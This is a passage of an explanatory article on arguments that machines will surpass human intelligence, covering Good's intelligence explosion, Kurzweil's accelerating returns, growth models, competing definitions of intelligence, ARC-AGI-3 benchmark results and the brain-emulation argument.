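# Arguments that AI will surpass human intelligence through technological acceleration

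## The argument and its four main versions

Many scientists and writers have argued that machines will become more intelligent than humans, because technology improves quickly and builds on its own results while the human brain changes little. The idea goes back at least to the 1950s. The statistician I. J. Good wrote its best-known version in 1965. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized it as the "singularity", and the inventor Ray Kurzweil tied it to a general law of technological progress. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers rewrote the argument as a list of premises so that opponents could see which one they had to deny.

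There are several arguments that AI will surpass human intelligence, with different premises and conclusions, though people tend to speak of them as one. Someone can accept that machines will surpass us in some distant century without accepting that they will do so by 2045, or that they will then become far more intelligent than us within a year.

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. Superintelligence is AI far more intelligent than the most intelligent human. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, suggests that this gap should be at least as large as the one between the most intelligent human and a mouse. Both definitions, and every version of the argument below, assume that the intelligence of a person and a machine can be compared.

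### Four versions

The least demanding version relies on progress at any speed whatever. Sam Harris, a neuroscientist and popular writer, has made it familiar.

1. Intelligence is information processing in a physical system.
2. People will go on improving their machines.
3. Human intelligence is not near the limit of what is possible.
4. So machines will eventually become more intelligent than humans.

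Slow progress would only delay the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence. A stronger objection is that progress might stop or level off before AI reaches the human level. Chalmers uses the word "defeater" for anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to prevent the research. All four versions of the argument hold only if there are no defeaters.

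A second line of argument compares speeds, as Stephen Hawking did when he warned that slow biological evolution would leave humans unable to compete.

1. Machines improve noticeably within months.
2. Human biology changes noticeably only over many generations.
3. When two things improve on the same scale, the faster eventually overtakes the slower, however far behind it starts.
4. So machines will overtake humans.

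Suppose humans score 100 on some scale and gain a thousandth of a point a year, while machines score 10 and gain one point a year. The machines pass the humans after just over 90 years, even though their progress never speeds up. *models of singularity extended abstract* (2011), a short catalogue of such scenarios, lists this case as "linear takeover" and notes that it need not involve any acceleration. Because evolution barely moves the human score within a century, the relative-speed version comes close to the any-progress version in practice. It adds a reply to anyone who expects human biology to keep pace. But premise 3 fails if machine progress stops before it passes the human level, so this version also needs the claim that machines can reach and exceed that level.

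Kurzweil's version adds a timetable. It rests on his "law of accelerating returns", the claim that the rate of progress of any evolutionary process, including technology, rises exponentially.

1. Technological progress speeds up by a general law.
2. The law covers the technologies on which machine intelligence depends, and it will hold at least until machines reach the human level.
3. At that pace the remaining distance will take decades, not centuries.
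4. So machines will surpass humans soon.

Premise 3 is needed because a law of acceleration can't give a date without an estimate of how far away human-level intelligence is. According to Chalmers, Kurzweil based his estimate on predictions of when engineers could emulate a whole human brain. Chalmers's impression was that most neuroscientists found those predictions too optimistic. Other forecasters extrapolated from trends in computer hardware, which Chalmers also distrusted because he thought finding the right algorithms was the harder problem.

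The self-improvement version comes from Good.

1. There will be a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so this machine will design better machines than humans can.
3. The same will be true of each machine in the series, and the improvements will neither dwindle away nor take longer and longer.
4. So machine intelligence will rise rapidly to a level far beyond ours.

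Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. Good called the rapid rise this would produce an "intelligence explosion". In his famous passage, he covers premise 2 and takes it for granted that the explosion follows, leaving the second half of premise 3 unstated. He also assumes premise 1, which is a large assumption because the other three versions are meant to prove it.

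| Premise | Any progress | Relative speed | Accelerating returns | Self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence is physical information processing | stated | assumed | assumed | assumed |
| Human intelligence is not near a limit | stated | assumed | assumed | assumed |
| Machines keep improving | stated | stated | stated | stated |
| Technology outpaces biological evolution | no | stated | no | no |
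| Progress accelerates by a general law | no | no | stated | no |
| Better machines design better machines, without fading returns | no | no | no | stated |
| Intelligence confers power | no | no | no | only the power to design machines |

The premise about power in the bottom row belongs to a further argument, about what would happen to us after AI surpassed human intelligence. Much of the worry about AI concerns power, but a machine could be more intelligent than any human and change very little. Only the self-improvement version uses part of that premise.

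### Origins and early dates

The word "singularity" entered the subject through *John von Neumann*, Ulam's obituary memoir of his friend, a mathematician and computer pioneer who died in 1957. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which he wrote looked as if it was heading for "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. He gave the idea one sentence in a long memoir and did not argue for it. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, took von Neumann to be thinking of ordinary progress, not superhuman minds.

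This seems right as a reading of that one sentence. However, von Neumann had also thought about machines that build machines. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, quote his work on self-reproducing automata, which he began in the late 1940s. He held that below a certain "critical size" an automaton can build only automata simpler than itself. Above that size the process "can become explosive", with each automaton producing more capable ones. He had no precise definition of the threshold, but this was an early form of the self-improvement version, some years before Good.

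In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. He guessed that the first one would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" and that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones. In a passage collected on the website organism.earth, he judged it "more probable than not" that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

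Vinge's 1993 essay makes a more careful forecast. He mentioned the writer Charles Platt's complaint that AI enthusiasts had been making claims of this kind for thirty years. To avoid a deadline that keeps receding, he gave a specific window, saying he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based this largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. Few forecasts in this area include a failure condition, but Vinge said that if he was wrong, he would expect hardware performance to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of chip design. He kept the same window in *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010), his notes for a conference talk.

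In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil predicted human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and its risks, had extrapolated hardware trends in a 1996 essay to predict a singularity by 2021. Chalmers reports that Yudkowsky later marked the essay obsolete and dropped the estimate.

Good's and Yudkowsky's dates have passed, Vinge's window closes in four years, and Kurzweil's dates are still ahead. Comparing the forecasts' accuracy calls for caution because they predict different events. Kurzweil's 2029 date is for human-level AI, Vinge's window is for something beyond any human, and Good's date was for something far beyond any human. A missed date is evidence against the method that produced it, which in Yudkowsky's case was hardware extrapolation. It is almost no evidence against the any-progress version, which names no date and is therefore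 harder to disprove but much less informative.

By 2007 the word "singularity" covered so many ideas that Yudkowsky tried to sort them in an essay for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), a research group that supports his work. He found three schools, each with a modest core claim and a stronger one.

The accelerating-change school, whose chief advocate is Kurzweil, holds that technological change speeds up further change, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Its strong claim is that the change follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so forecasters can date the arrival of AI fairly precisely. Vinge's event-horizon school holds that minds better than ours will make the future different in kind from anything before. Its strong claim is that the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable, just as you could not know where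 the chess computer Deep Blue would move unless you played at its level. The intelligence-explosion school of Good and Yudkowsky holds that technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop, because intelligence produces technology. Its strong claim is that each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction, until the process reaches physical limits.

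Yudkowsky's main point was that the schools' core claims support one another, but their strong claims tend to conflict. For example, a forecaster might extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of superhuman AI to 2099. On the strong event-horizon view, nobody can make such a forecast. On the strong intelligence-explosion view, the forecast is far too slow, because machines would by then be doing the research at machine speed. Two of the schools correspond to the accelerating-returns and self-improvement versions above, so those versions conflict in the same way. One can use Kurzweil's curve to estimate when machines will reach the human level and Good's reasoning to predict what follows, but then the curve must stop applying once machines reach that level. The event-horizon school has no counterpart among the four versions, because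 it concerns what we can know about the world after machines have passed us, not whether they will.

### Four kinds of growth

Writers on this subject often use "fast", "accelerating" and "exponential" interchangeably, though the words describe different curves. Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Exponential growth adds the same percentage, so every doubling takes the same time. In hyperbolic growth, each doubling time is shorter than the last by a constant factor. An S-curve looks exponential at first, then flattens as it nears a limit.

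All four quantities in the table start at 1 and reach 2 after ten years. Each later doubling of the hyperbolic quantity takes half as long as the one before, and the S-curve has a ceiling of 10.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4 | 2.7 |
| 19 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 20 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 3 | 4 | infinite | 3.6 |
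| 40 | 5 | 16 | – | 7.4 |
| 60 | 7 | 64 | – | 9.4 |

The hyperbolic column ends at year 20 because its doubling times, 10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 and so on, add up to 20, so infinitely many doublings fit into those 20 years. The exponential column has no such end date because it keeps doubling every ten years forever. At year 15, the exponential and the S-curve are so close that someone measuring a real technology with ordinary measurement error could not tell them apart, even though their values differ by a factor of almost seven by year 60.

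One equation covers three of the columns. If A is the quantity that grows, its rate of growth is

dA/dt = k·A^r

where k is a constant and r is the returns exponent, which measures how strongly growth depends on what has already accumulated. With r = 0 growth is linear and with r = 1 it is exponential. Any r above 1 gives hyperbolic growth (the table uses r = 2). To get the S-curve, multiply the exponential rule by a factor that shrinks to zero as A approaches its ceiling.

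A small change in assumptions can move a model across the r = 1 threshold. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the world's knowledge grows at a rate set by the world's computing power. If computing power is proportional to knowledge, growth is exponential. If knowledge instead raises both the power of each computer and the number of computers, total computing power grows with the square of knowledge, and knowledge reaches infinity in a finite time. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, reviewed a range of such models and concluded that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth. This conclusion applies to the models, and whether returns in actual research increase is an empirical question.

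In a well-known example, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a hyperbolic curve to 24 estimates of world population going back to the time of Christ. They noted that crowding usually slows the growth of animal populations in a limited space, producing an S-curve. But because humans communicate and cooperate, they suggested, more people might mean better technology and even faster growth. Their curve matched the estimates with a typical error of about 7 percent and went to infinity in late 2026, give or take five and a half years. As a joke, they chose Friday, 13 November, von Foerster's birthday, as the exact date, which passed last month. According to Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, the curve implied that a population doubling about every 30 years in 1960 would be doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end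 of 2025.

World population is a little over 8 billion. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the historian Alan MacEachern says the equation's projections were fairly accurate through the 1960s, 70s and 80s and began to falter only around 1993. The biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that the model failed because it left no room for people choosing to have fewer children. The 1960 paper did end with a call to cut the birth rate by about half, though it described this as extraordinarily difficult to arrange.

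The population case closely resembles the self-improvement version, since both rest on a quantity that feeds its own growth. The AI case does not necessarily fail in the same way, because parents had reasons to want fewer children and there may be no matching reason to want less intelligence. But the population case shows that a curve can fit two thousand years of data, predict well for three more decades, and then fail because of a factor the equation left out.

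No real quantity reaches infinity, and Chalmers points out that finite energy alone rules it out. Every hyperbolic trend must therefore break before the date when it would become infinite, and the useful question is how far growth gets before it does.

In mathematics, a "singularity" is a point at which a quantity grows without bound. CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* traces the borrowed term to that use. Chalmers distinguishes the strict sense from a loose one, in which ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences, and from a middle one that he prefers, which is Good's intelligence explosion with or without infinities. Speakers switch between these senses. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity", but also described the transition as part of "one crazy exponential" with no single tipping point. He may be right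 in the loose sense, but an exponential has no singularity in the mathematical sense.

### Eventually, soon and explosively

The curves show that three conclusions are distinct: that machines will eventually surpass humans, that they will do so soon, and that their intelligence will grow explosively.

The any-progress and relative-speed versions support only the claim that AI will "eventually" surpass human intelligence, which would still be true if it took a thousand years. Showing that it will happen "soon" requires a rate of progress and an estimate of the distance left, and writers differ on how soon counts. Chalmers deliberately claimed only "within centuries". Writing in 2010, he thought human-level AI more likely than not before 2100 but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades, while Vinge and Kurzweil were discussing dates before 2030. "Explosively" means that each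 gain arrives faster than the one before, and it doesn't specify a date. An intelligence explosion could begin three hundred years from now, and machines could pass us next year through linear progress if they were already close.

In the growth table, if the human level is 3, the hyperbolic curve crosses it after about 13 years, the exponential after 16, the S-curve after 17 and the straight line after 20. Because all four cross within seven years of one another, the date of the crossing would be weak evidence of whether an explosion was under way. If the human level is 50, the hyperbolic curve crosses it after just under 20 years, the exponential after about 56 and the straight line after 490. The S-curve never reaches it because its ceiling is 10.

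## What it means to be more intelligent than humans

A machine can surpass humans only on a scale that measures both. Chess has such a scale, because its ratings rank people and programs together. Intelligence has several competing scales, and a machine can be far ahead of humans on one and behind on another.

### The general factor in human tests

In 1905 the French psychologist Alfred Binet built the first modern intelligence test from thirty short tasks, such as counting coins and remembering digits. At about the same time, the English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others. Statisticians can extract what the tests have in common, which they call g, for general intelligence. In the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which most modern test designers follow, g is at the top. Below it are broad abilities such as reasoning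 and short-term memory, and below those are more than 80 narrow ones, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026).

An IQ score ranks a person against other people. Test designers set the average at 100 and, in the United States, the standard deviation at 15, so only about one person in 740 scores above 145. The scale effectively ends at roughly 195, a score that corresponds to one person in eight billion, the world's population. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) rejected IQ-style scoring for machines because some machines might outperform others by many orders of magnitude, and the comparison population would change with every advance in technology.

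The correlations behind g describe how people differ from one another. People all have the same kind of brain, and illness or good schooling can affect many abilities at once, so the abilities tend to rise and fall together across a population. Machines need not follow this pattern. Someone who can multiply ten-digit numbers in their head will probably do well on a reasoning test too, but a pocket calculator multiplies them faster and can't reason at all. Chalmers notes that many researchers accept g, while the statistician Cosma Shalizi considers it an artifact. Whoever is right, Chalmers thinks it far from obvious that correlations found in humans will carry over to artificial systems. We can therefore infer less about a machine's other abilities from a high score on a reasoning test than we could about a person's from the same score.

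### Achieving goals in many environments

Legg and Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that would fit any agent, whether a person, a dog or a program. They collected experts' definitions, summarized them as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then expressed that as a formula.

In their set-up an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent answers with an action. In one of their examples the agent guesses how many heads will show when two coins land, and it wins a dollar if the guess is right. With fair coins it should always guess one. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess. Almost any game, exam or job can be fitted into this pattern. An agent's universal intelligence is the reward it can expect, added up over all environments,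 with simple environments counting for more:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent: a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- μ is an environment: a rule that takes the same history and gives the probability of each next observation and reward.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. No environment pays out more than 1 in total, so V lies between 0 and 1.
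- E is the set of all environments that keep to this limit and whose probabilities a computer could calculate.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of description halves it.

Legg and Hutter needed unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments. They gave simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests also reward a preference for simplicity. An intelligent person continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same four numbers and then 58.

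Specialists score badly because of the weights. Suppose chess took 20 bits to describe (it would really take far more) and some simpler game took 10. Chess would then have a weight of about one in a million and the simpler game about one in a thousand. A program that plays perfect chess and nothing else would gain a millionth of a point. A clumsy learner that collected only a hundredth of the available reward in the simpler game would gain ten times as much. Legg and Hutter conclude that Deep Blue has very low universal intelligence, lower than that of a basic program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

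Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes it as computable only in the limit, which makes it hard to turn into a practical test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. Under these weights, an agent that does superbly in one complicated environment, such as the economy, gets almost no credit for it. The weights also depend on the programming language used for the descriptions. Switching languages changes K by at most a constant, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small, but a change of 10 bits in K changes a weight by a factor of about a thousand.

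### Learning efficiently

François Chollet, an AI researcher who co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, objects to measuring intelligence by skill. A programmer can give a machine almost any amount of skill at a task by building in knowledge of it or by letting it practice without limit. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, and described skill as "merely the output of the process of intelligence". His measure applies to a stated range of tasks and accounts for what the system knew at the start (its "priors"), how much it practiced, and how far the new situations differ from those it practiced on.

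Suppose two people learn a card game, and one plays well after five rounds and the other after five hundred. After five hundred rounds, they would score the same on a test of skill, but the first is more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

The definition doesn't specify which inputs to count. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, lists training data, built-in knowledge and the computation used in training and in answering as candidates. A language model that has read far more text than anyone could in a lifetime seems to use training data inefficiently, yet it might need very little practice at a new game. Efficiency also seems to be an incomplete measure of intelligence, since a seventy-year-old physicist may learn more slowly than a student and still solve problems that the student can't. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, accepts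 that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that intelligence reduces to it.

### Matching an educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult, a higher bar than an average human. It draws on human intelligence tests and gives 10 percent of the score to each of ten domains from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed.

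GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, scored 27 percent, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57 percent. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but both models scored zero for storing long-term memories.

Whether 57 percent means "more than halfway to human" depends on how the domain scores are combined. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines a system that earns nine points for speed and none for storing memories, and asks whether anything that retains nothing between sessions is generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) attributes this problem to the simple average, which lets strength in one domain make up for a complete lack of ability in another. If Hendrycks and colleagues had multiplied the ten scores instead of adding them, both models would have scored zero overall, because each scored zero in at least one domain.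 *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) interprets the definition as requiring a model to match humans in every domain. On that reading, a model that falls short in any domain fails, whatever its average.

The scale also stops at 100 percent, so it can show that a machine has reached the level of an educated adult but cannot measure superintelligence.

### Is intelligence one quantity?

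Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* against the common picture of intelligence as a single scale, with mice low down, humans higher up and machines about to pass them. He thinks there are many kinds of thinking, which different minds combine in different proportions. A squirrel, for example, remembers where it buried thousands of nuts, which no human could do. On this view, "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. Kelly also drew on engineering to argue that no design can be the best at everything, because improving one ability means giving up some of another.

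Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued that even human intelligence is specialized. In one of his thought experiments, a device scrambles the roughly one million fibers of a person's optic nerve in a fixed pattern. All the information still reaches the brain, but the person could hardly learn to see with it, because the visual system depends on neighboring fibers carrying neighboring parts of the image. LeCun argues that we think our intelligence is general because we rarely notice the problems we can't solve.

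LeCun's point is an objection to definitions of intelligence that treat all conceivable problems alike. It is a weaker objection to Legg and Hutter's definition, which excludes environments that no computer could describe and gives little weight to those without much structure. It also doesn't rule out machines surpassing humans, because if human minds are specialized, a machine might surpass them by being less specialized.

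Kelly's objection needs a different answer. The simplest is to define "more intelligent" without using a scale. One system is more intelligent than another if it is at least as good at every intellectual task and better at some. This is close to Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine. Even if there are a hundred unrelated kinds of thinking, it is clear what it would mean for a machine to be better than humans at all of them. Kelly's point about trade-offs doesn't rule this out, because a machine could outperform humans at every task even if a specialized machine were better still at each one.

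However, this standard leaves most pairs of minds unranked. By this standard, a person isn't more intelligent than a squirrel if remembering where nuts are buried counts as an intellectual task. Similarly, a machine could do nearly all scientific work better than people and still fall short because it is worse at judging jokes. In practice, people have to choose which tasks matter, and they will choose different ones.

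The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence humans devise will be so human-centered that it distorts what it measures. Chalmers replied that such a measure at least captures something humans care about, so a machine that far exceeded us on it would still matter enormously.

### The rescaling objection

People who agree on how to rank minds can still disagree about which numerical scale to use. Ord's example is the Elo rating in chess. It is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, on which a player twice as strong as another wins at odds of two to one. A lead of 400 Elo points corresponds to odds of ten to one. If a program gains 400 points every decade, the same results can be described as steady improvement on the Elo scale or as a tenfold increase in strength every decade on the more basic one.

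This matters for the idea of an intelligence explosion, because if machine intelligence grows exponentially on one measure, it grows linearly on the logarithm of that measure.

| Growth on the original scale | Growth on its logarithm |
|---|---|
| Exponential | Linear |
| Exponential growth in the number of doublings | Exponential |
| Hyperbolic | Slower, but still infinite at the same date |

Chalmers concedes that for almost any measure on which his argument works, there will be a rescaled one on which it fails. He replies that the only measures worth using are those that agree well enough with our intuitive sense of how far apart two minds are. A machine that scored far above us on such a measure would then really be far more intelligent than us. This is reasonable when comparing humans with mice, but our intuitions may be little help in judging how far apart two machines are when both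 are more intelligent than any human.

Ord shows that when a quantity becomes infinite at a finite date, its logarithm becomes infinite on the same date. By contrast, when a quantity merely grows faster than exponentially, its logarithm may not. But the infinity can disappear on a scale with a maximum. If the average time between a system's errors goes to infinity, the percentage of questions it gets right only rises to 100. Ord warns that the popular measure of how long a task AI can complete behaves somewhat like time between errors.

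Changing the scale used to measure intelligence doesn't change the order in which things happen. If a machine is worse than every human mathematician this year and better than all of them next year, that is true on every scale that ranks them in the same order. So the objection applies to "explosively" but not to "eventually" or "soon". Forecasters who predict an explosion do better to state it in units that are meaningful on their own, such as the number of years between one achievement and the next.

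### Chalmers's argument without intelligence

Chalmers also restated his argument without mentioning intelligence. This version requires a self-amplifying capacity G, meaning that a system with more G is at least proportionately better at creating systems with G. It also requires that people can create systems with more G than they have themselves, and that some capacity H that we care about rises when G rises far enough. For example, G might be programming ability and H some kind of reasoning.

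In his formal version, G(x) is a number that measures how much of the capacity system x has, and G′(x) is the highest G of any system that x could create. The conditions on G are:

1. G′(humans) > G(humans).
2. For any systems a and b in the chain that starts with us, if G(a) > G(b), then G′(a)/G′(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b).

Suppose humans score 100 on G and can build a system that scores 110. That system has 1.1 times our G, so by condition 2 it can build one that scores at least 1.1 times as high as the best we can build, or at least 121. The next scores at least 133. If there are no defeaters and condition 2 holds at every step, G rises more than a hundredfold after 49 generations.

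H can be tied to G much more loosely, as long as some level of G guarantees each level of H. If a hundredfold rise in H requires a thousandfold rise in G, 73 generations are enough to produce it. The calculation gives no dates, since a generation could take a week or a decade.

This answers Kelly, because programming ability can grow even if there is no such thing as intelligence in general. It doesn't answer the rescaling objection, because condition 2 compares ratios, and taking logarithms changes those ratios. Condition 2 is also a form of what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the most crucial assumption in his argument.

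The link between G and H is also uncertain, because capacities that correlate in humans may not correlate in AI. Ord observes that much recent progress in AI has come from training on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and that performance may level off where no such check exists. AI could then improve rapidly at programming but not at, say, political judgment. Chalmers argues that G need only correlate with the ability to *create* systems that have H. In his example, good designers aren't especially likely to be happy, but they may be better at designing happy systems. He considers the strength of these correlations an open question.

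### Hard cases

The table applies each definition to things that are superhuman in some respect, comparing them with an educated adult. "Better at everything" refers to the standard that needs no scale.

| | Calculator | Chess engine | Ordinary mind run 1,000 times faster | Large company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | far below | far below | equal | probably above |
| Chollet | far below | far below | equal | unclear |
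| Hendrycks and colleagues | far below | far below | equal | outside the definition |
| Better at everything | no | no | only against the clock | nearly, if time allows |

A useful definition of intelligence should not rank a calculator or a chess engine above humans. Legg and Hutter observe that arithmetic and memory tasks once seemed to be hallmarks of human intelligence but turned out to be trivial for machines. Chollet's definition, which is based on how efficiently a system learns new skills, also rules out chess programs that learn. DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess, but it needed millions of games against itself, far more practice than any grandmaster gets.

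A mind that thinks like an ordinary person but much faster is harder to classify. Speed makes no difference in Legg and Hutter's set-up, because the environment waits for the agent's move. Chollet measures learning per unit of experience, not per hour. Hendrycks and colleagues count speed as one domain in ten, but an educated adult already gets full marks in it. Chalmers stipulates that extra speed alone doesn't count as extra intelligence. Yet this mind would finish ten years of research in under four days. It would never solve a problem that an ordinary person couldn't solve given unlimited time, but such minds would change the world about as much as many people expect superintelligence to. Anyone forecasting that AI will "surpass human intelligence" should say whether speed counts.

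A large company can do anything its best employee can do, by giving that employee the job, and much that no single person could. It receives information, acts and pursues goals, so it is an agent in Legg and Hutter's sense. If companies count, superhuman intelligence has existed for centuries, and the claim that it is coming is no longer interesting. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing AI with an individual, leaving out the combined knowledge and skills of many people. The economist Robin Hanson, by contrast, includes groups. In reply to Chalmers, he argued that growing human communities would eventually reach superintelligence by themselves. Chalmers answered that they would need far longer than centuries. The choice of comparison matters because a machine could outdo every individual researcher and still fall short of a research laboratory.

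### Present models and ARC-AGI-3

Current AI models are the hardest case to judge because their abilities are so uneven. Recent evidence of this comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test in the spirit of Chollet's definition that ARC Prize launched on 25 March 2026. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to find out by experiment what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Players score higher the fewer actions they need compared with a human baseline. To set that baseline, ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public before the launch and took the median number of actions for each level among those who finished.

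ARC Prize reports results under two conditions. In the standard setup, every model gets the same minimal interface and can carry forward only the notes it writes. In the "Provider Adapter" setup, a model can also use its developer's tools for managing memory, such as keeping its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compressing long histories.

| 2026 | Model | Standard | Adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
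| May | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The May scores come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the Opus 5 score from its *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and the September scores from its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The GPT-5.6 score and the adapted scores for November come from ARC Prize's *Results* page. The page doesn't label the setup, but its GPT-6 score matches the adapted one. The standard scores for November come from two posts by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026). *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quotes ARC Prize for the GPT-6.2 score, and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports Fable's.

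Part of the rise came from the setup. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent once it could keep its reasoning and compress its history. Which setup is fairer depends on what one wants to know. The standard setup compares models on equal terms, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should manage the games under those conditions. People use the models in ways closer to the adapted setup.

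In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human median on 96 percent of levels, and on average about half as many. ARC Prize had expected humans to remain more efficient than machines in this way. People can solve every game, but OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored only 48 percent on the public set. The best models are now clearly ahead of the average human on this test.

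That result still covers only practice within a game. The action count leaves out what the model learned in training, which Chollet's definition would also take into account. ARC Prize doesn't call Astra an AGI, because the games are small and closed, with fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world. In *OpenAI's amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, called the model amazing but thought many of its admirers had committed the fallacy of composition, assuming that what holds for a part holds for the whole.

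Other models' results show why the inference is risky. Inkling 2 Small, which the company Thinking Machines released in November, scored 96.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1, an earlier test of abstract puzzles, but only 2.55 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Such a gap between two reasoning tests would be very surprising in a person. The strongest models no longer have this gap, but they could have others that the games don't test. For example, no game requires a player to remember something a week after learning it, an ability for which Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a zero.

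## Whether machines can match and exceed the human brain

Further work may close the gaps in current models, or the gaps may be signs of something that brains can do and machines can't. Every version of the argument works only if the gaps can be closed. Chalmers gave two reasons to think they can, one based on the possibility of copying a brain and the other on evolution, and neither depends on how good existing models are.

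### Emulating the brain

To emulate a brain is to simulate its internal processes closely enough to reproduce roughly how it behaves. The emulation argument runs as follows.

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will be able to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be human-level AI.
4. So there will be human-level AI before long, if there are no defeaters.

A machine here means a complex system whose parts interact according to laws. The heart and the liver fit this definition, and there is little biological reason to treat the brain as an exception. Chalmers supports premise 2 by arguing that a computer can simulate physical processes as closely as we like, and that simulating all the physical processes in a machine amounts to emulating it. Premise 3 is close to a definition, because if we judge intelligence by behavior, a copy that behaves much like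 a person is about as intelligent as that person.

Premise 2 is the hardest to defend, because something can be possible in principle and still take a very long time. Arkady Plotnitsky, who works in cultural studies, objected that the brain may be too complex to emulate soon. Chalmers answered with a schedule based on what he admitted were rough guesses. He allowed the rest of this century for simulating individual cells and their connections, another century for whatever else matters inside neurons and in the brain's overall layout, and one more for the body and its surroundings.

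Nobody has emulated a human brain, and AI may well reach human-level intelligence by another route. The argument is still useful for identifying what someone must deny to believe that human-level AI is impossible.

### Objections to machine intelligence

The philosopher J. R. Lucas used a theorem of Kurt Gödel's to argue against premise 1 in 1961. Gödel had proved that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true sentence unprovable. Lucas argued that a computer works by formal rules, so there is a true sentence that it can't prove but that a human mathematician can see is true. He concluded that the mathematician can't be equivalent to any computer. The usual reply is that the mathematician can see that the sentence is true only if she knows that the rules are consistent, and nobody has shown that people could know this about rules as complicated as a brain's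 would be.

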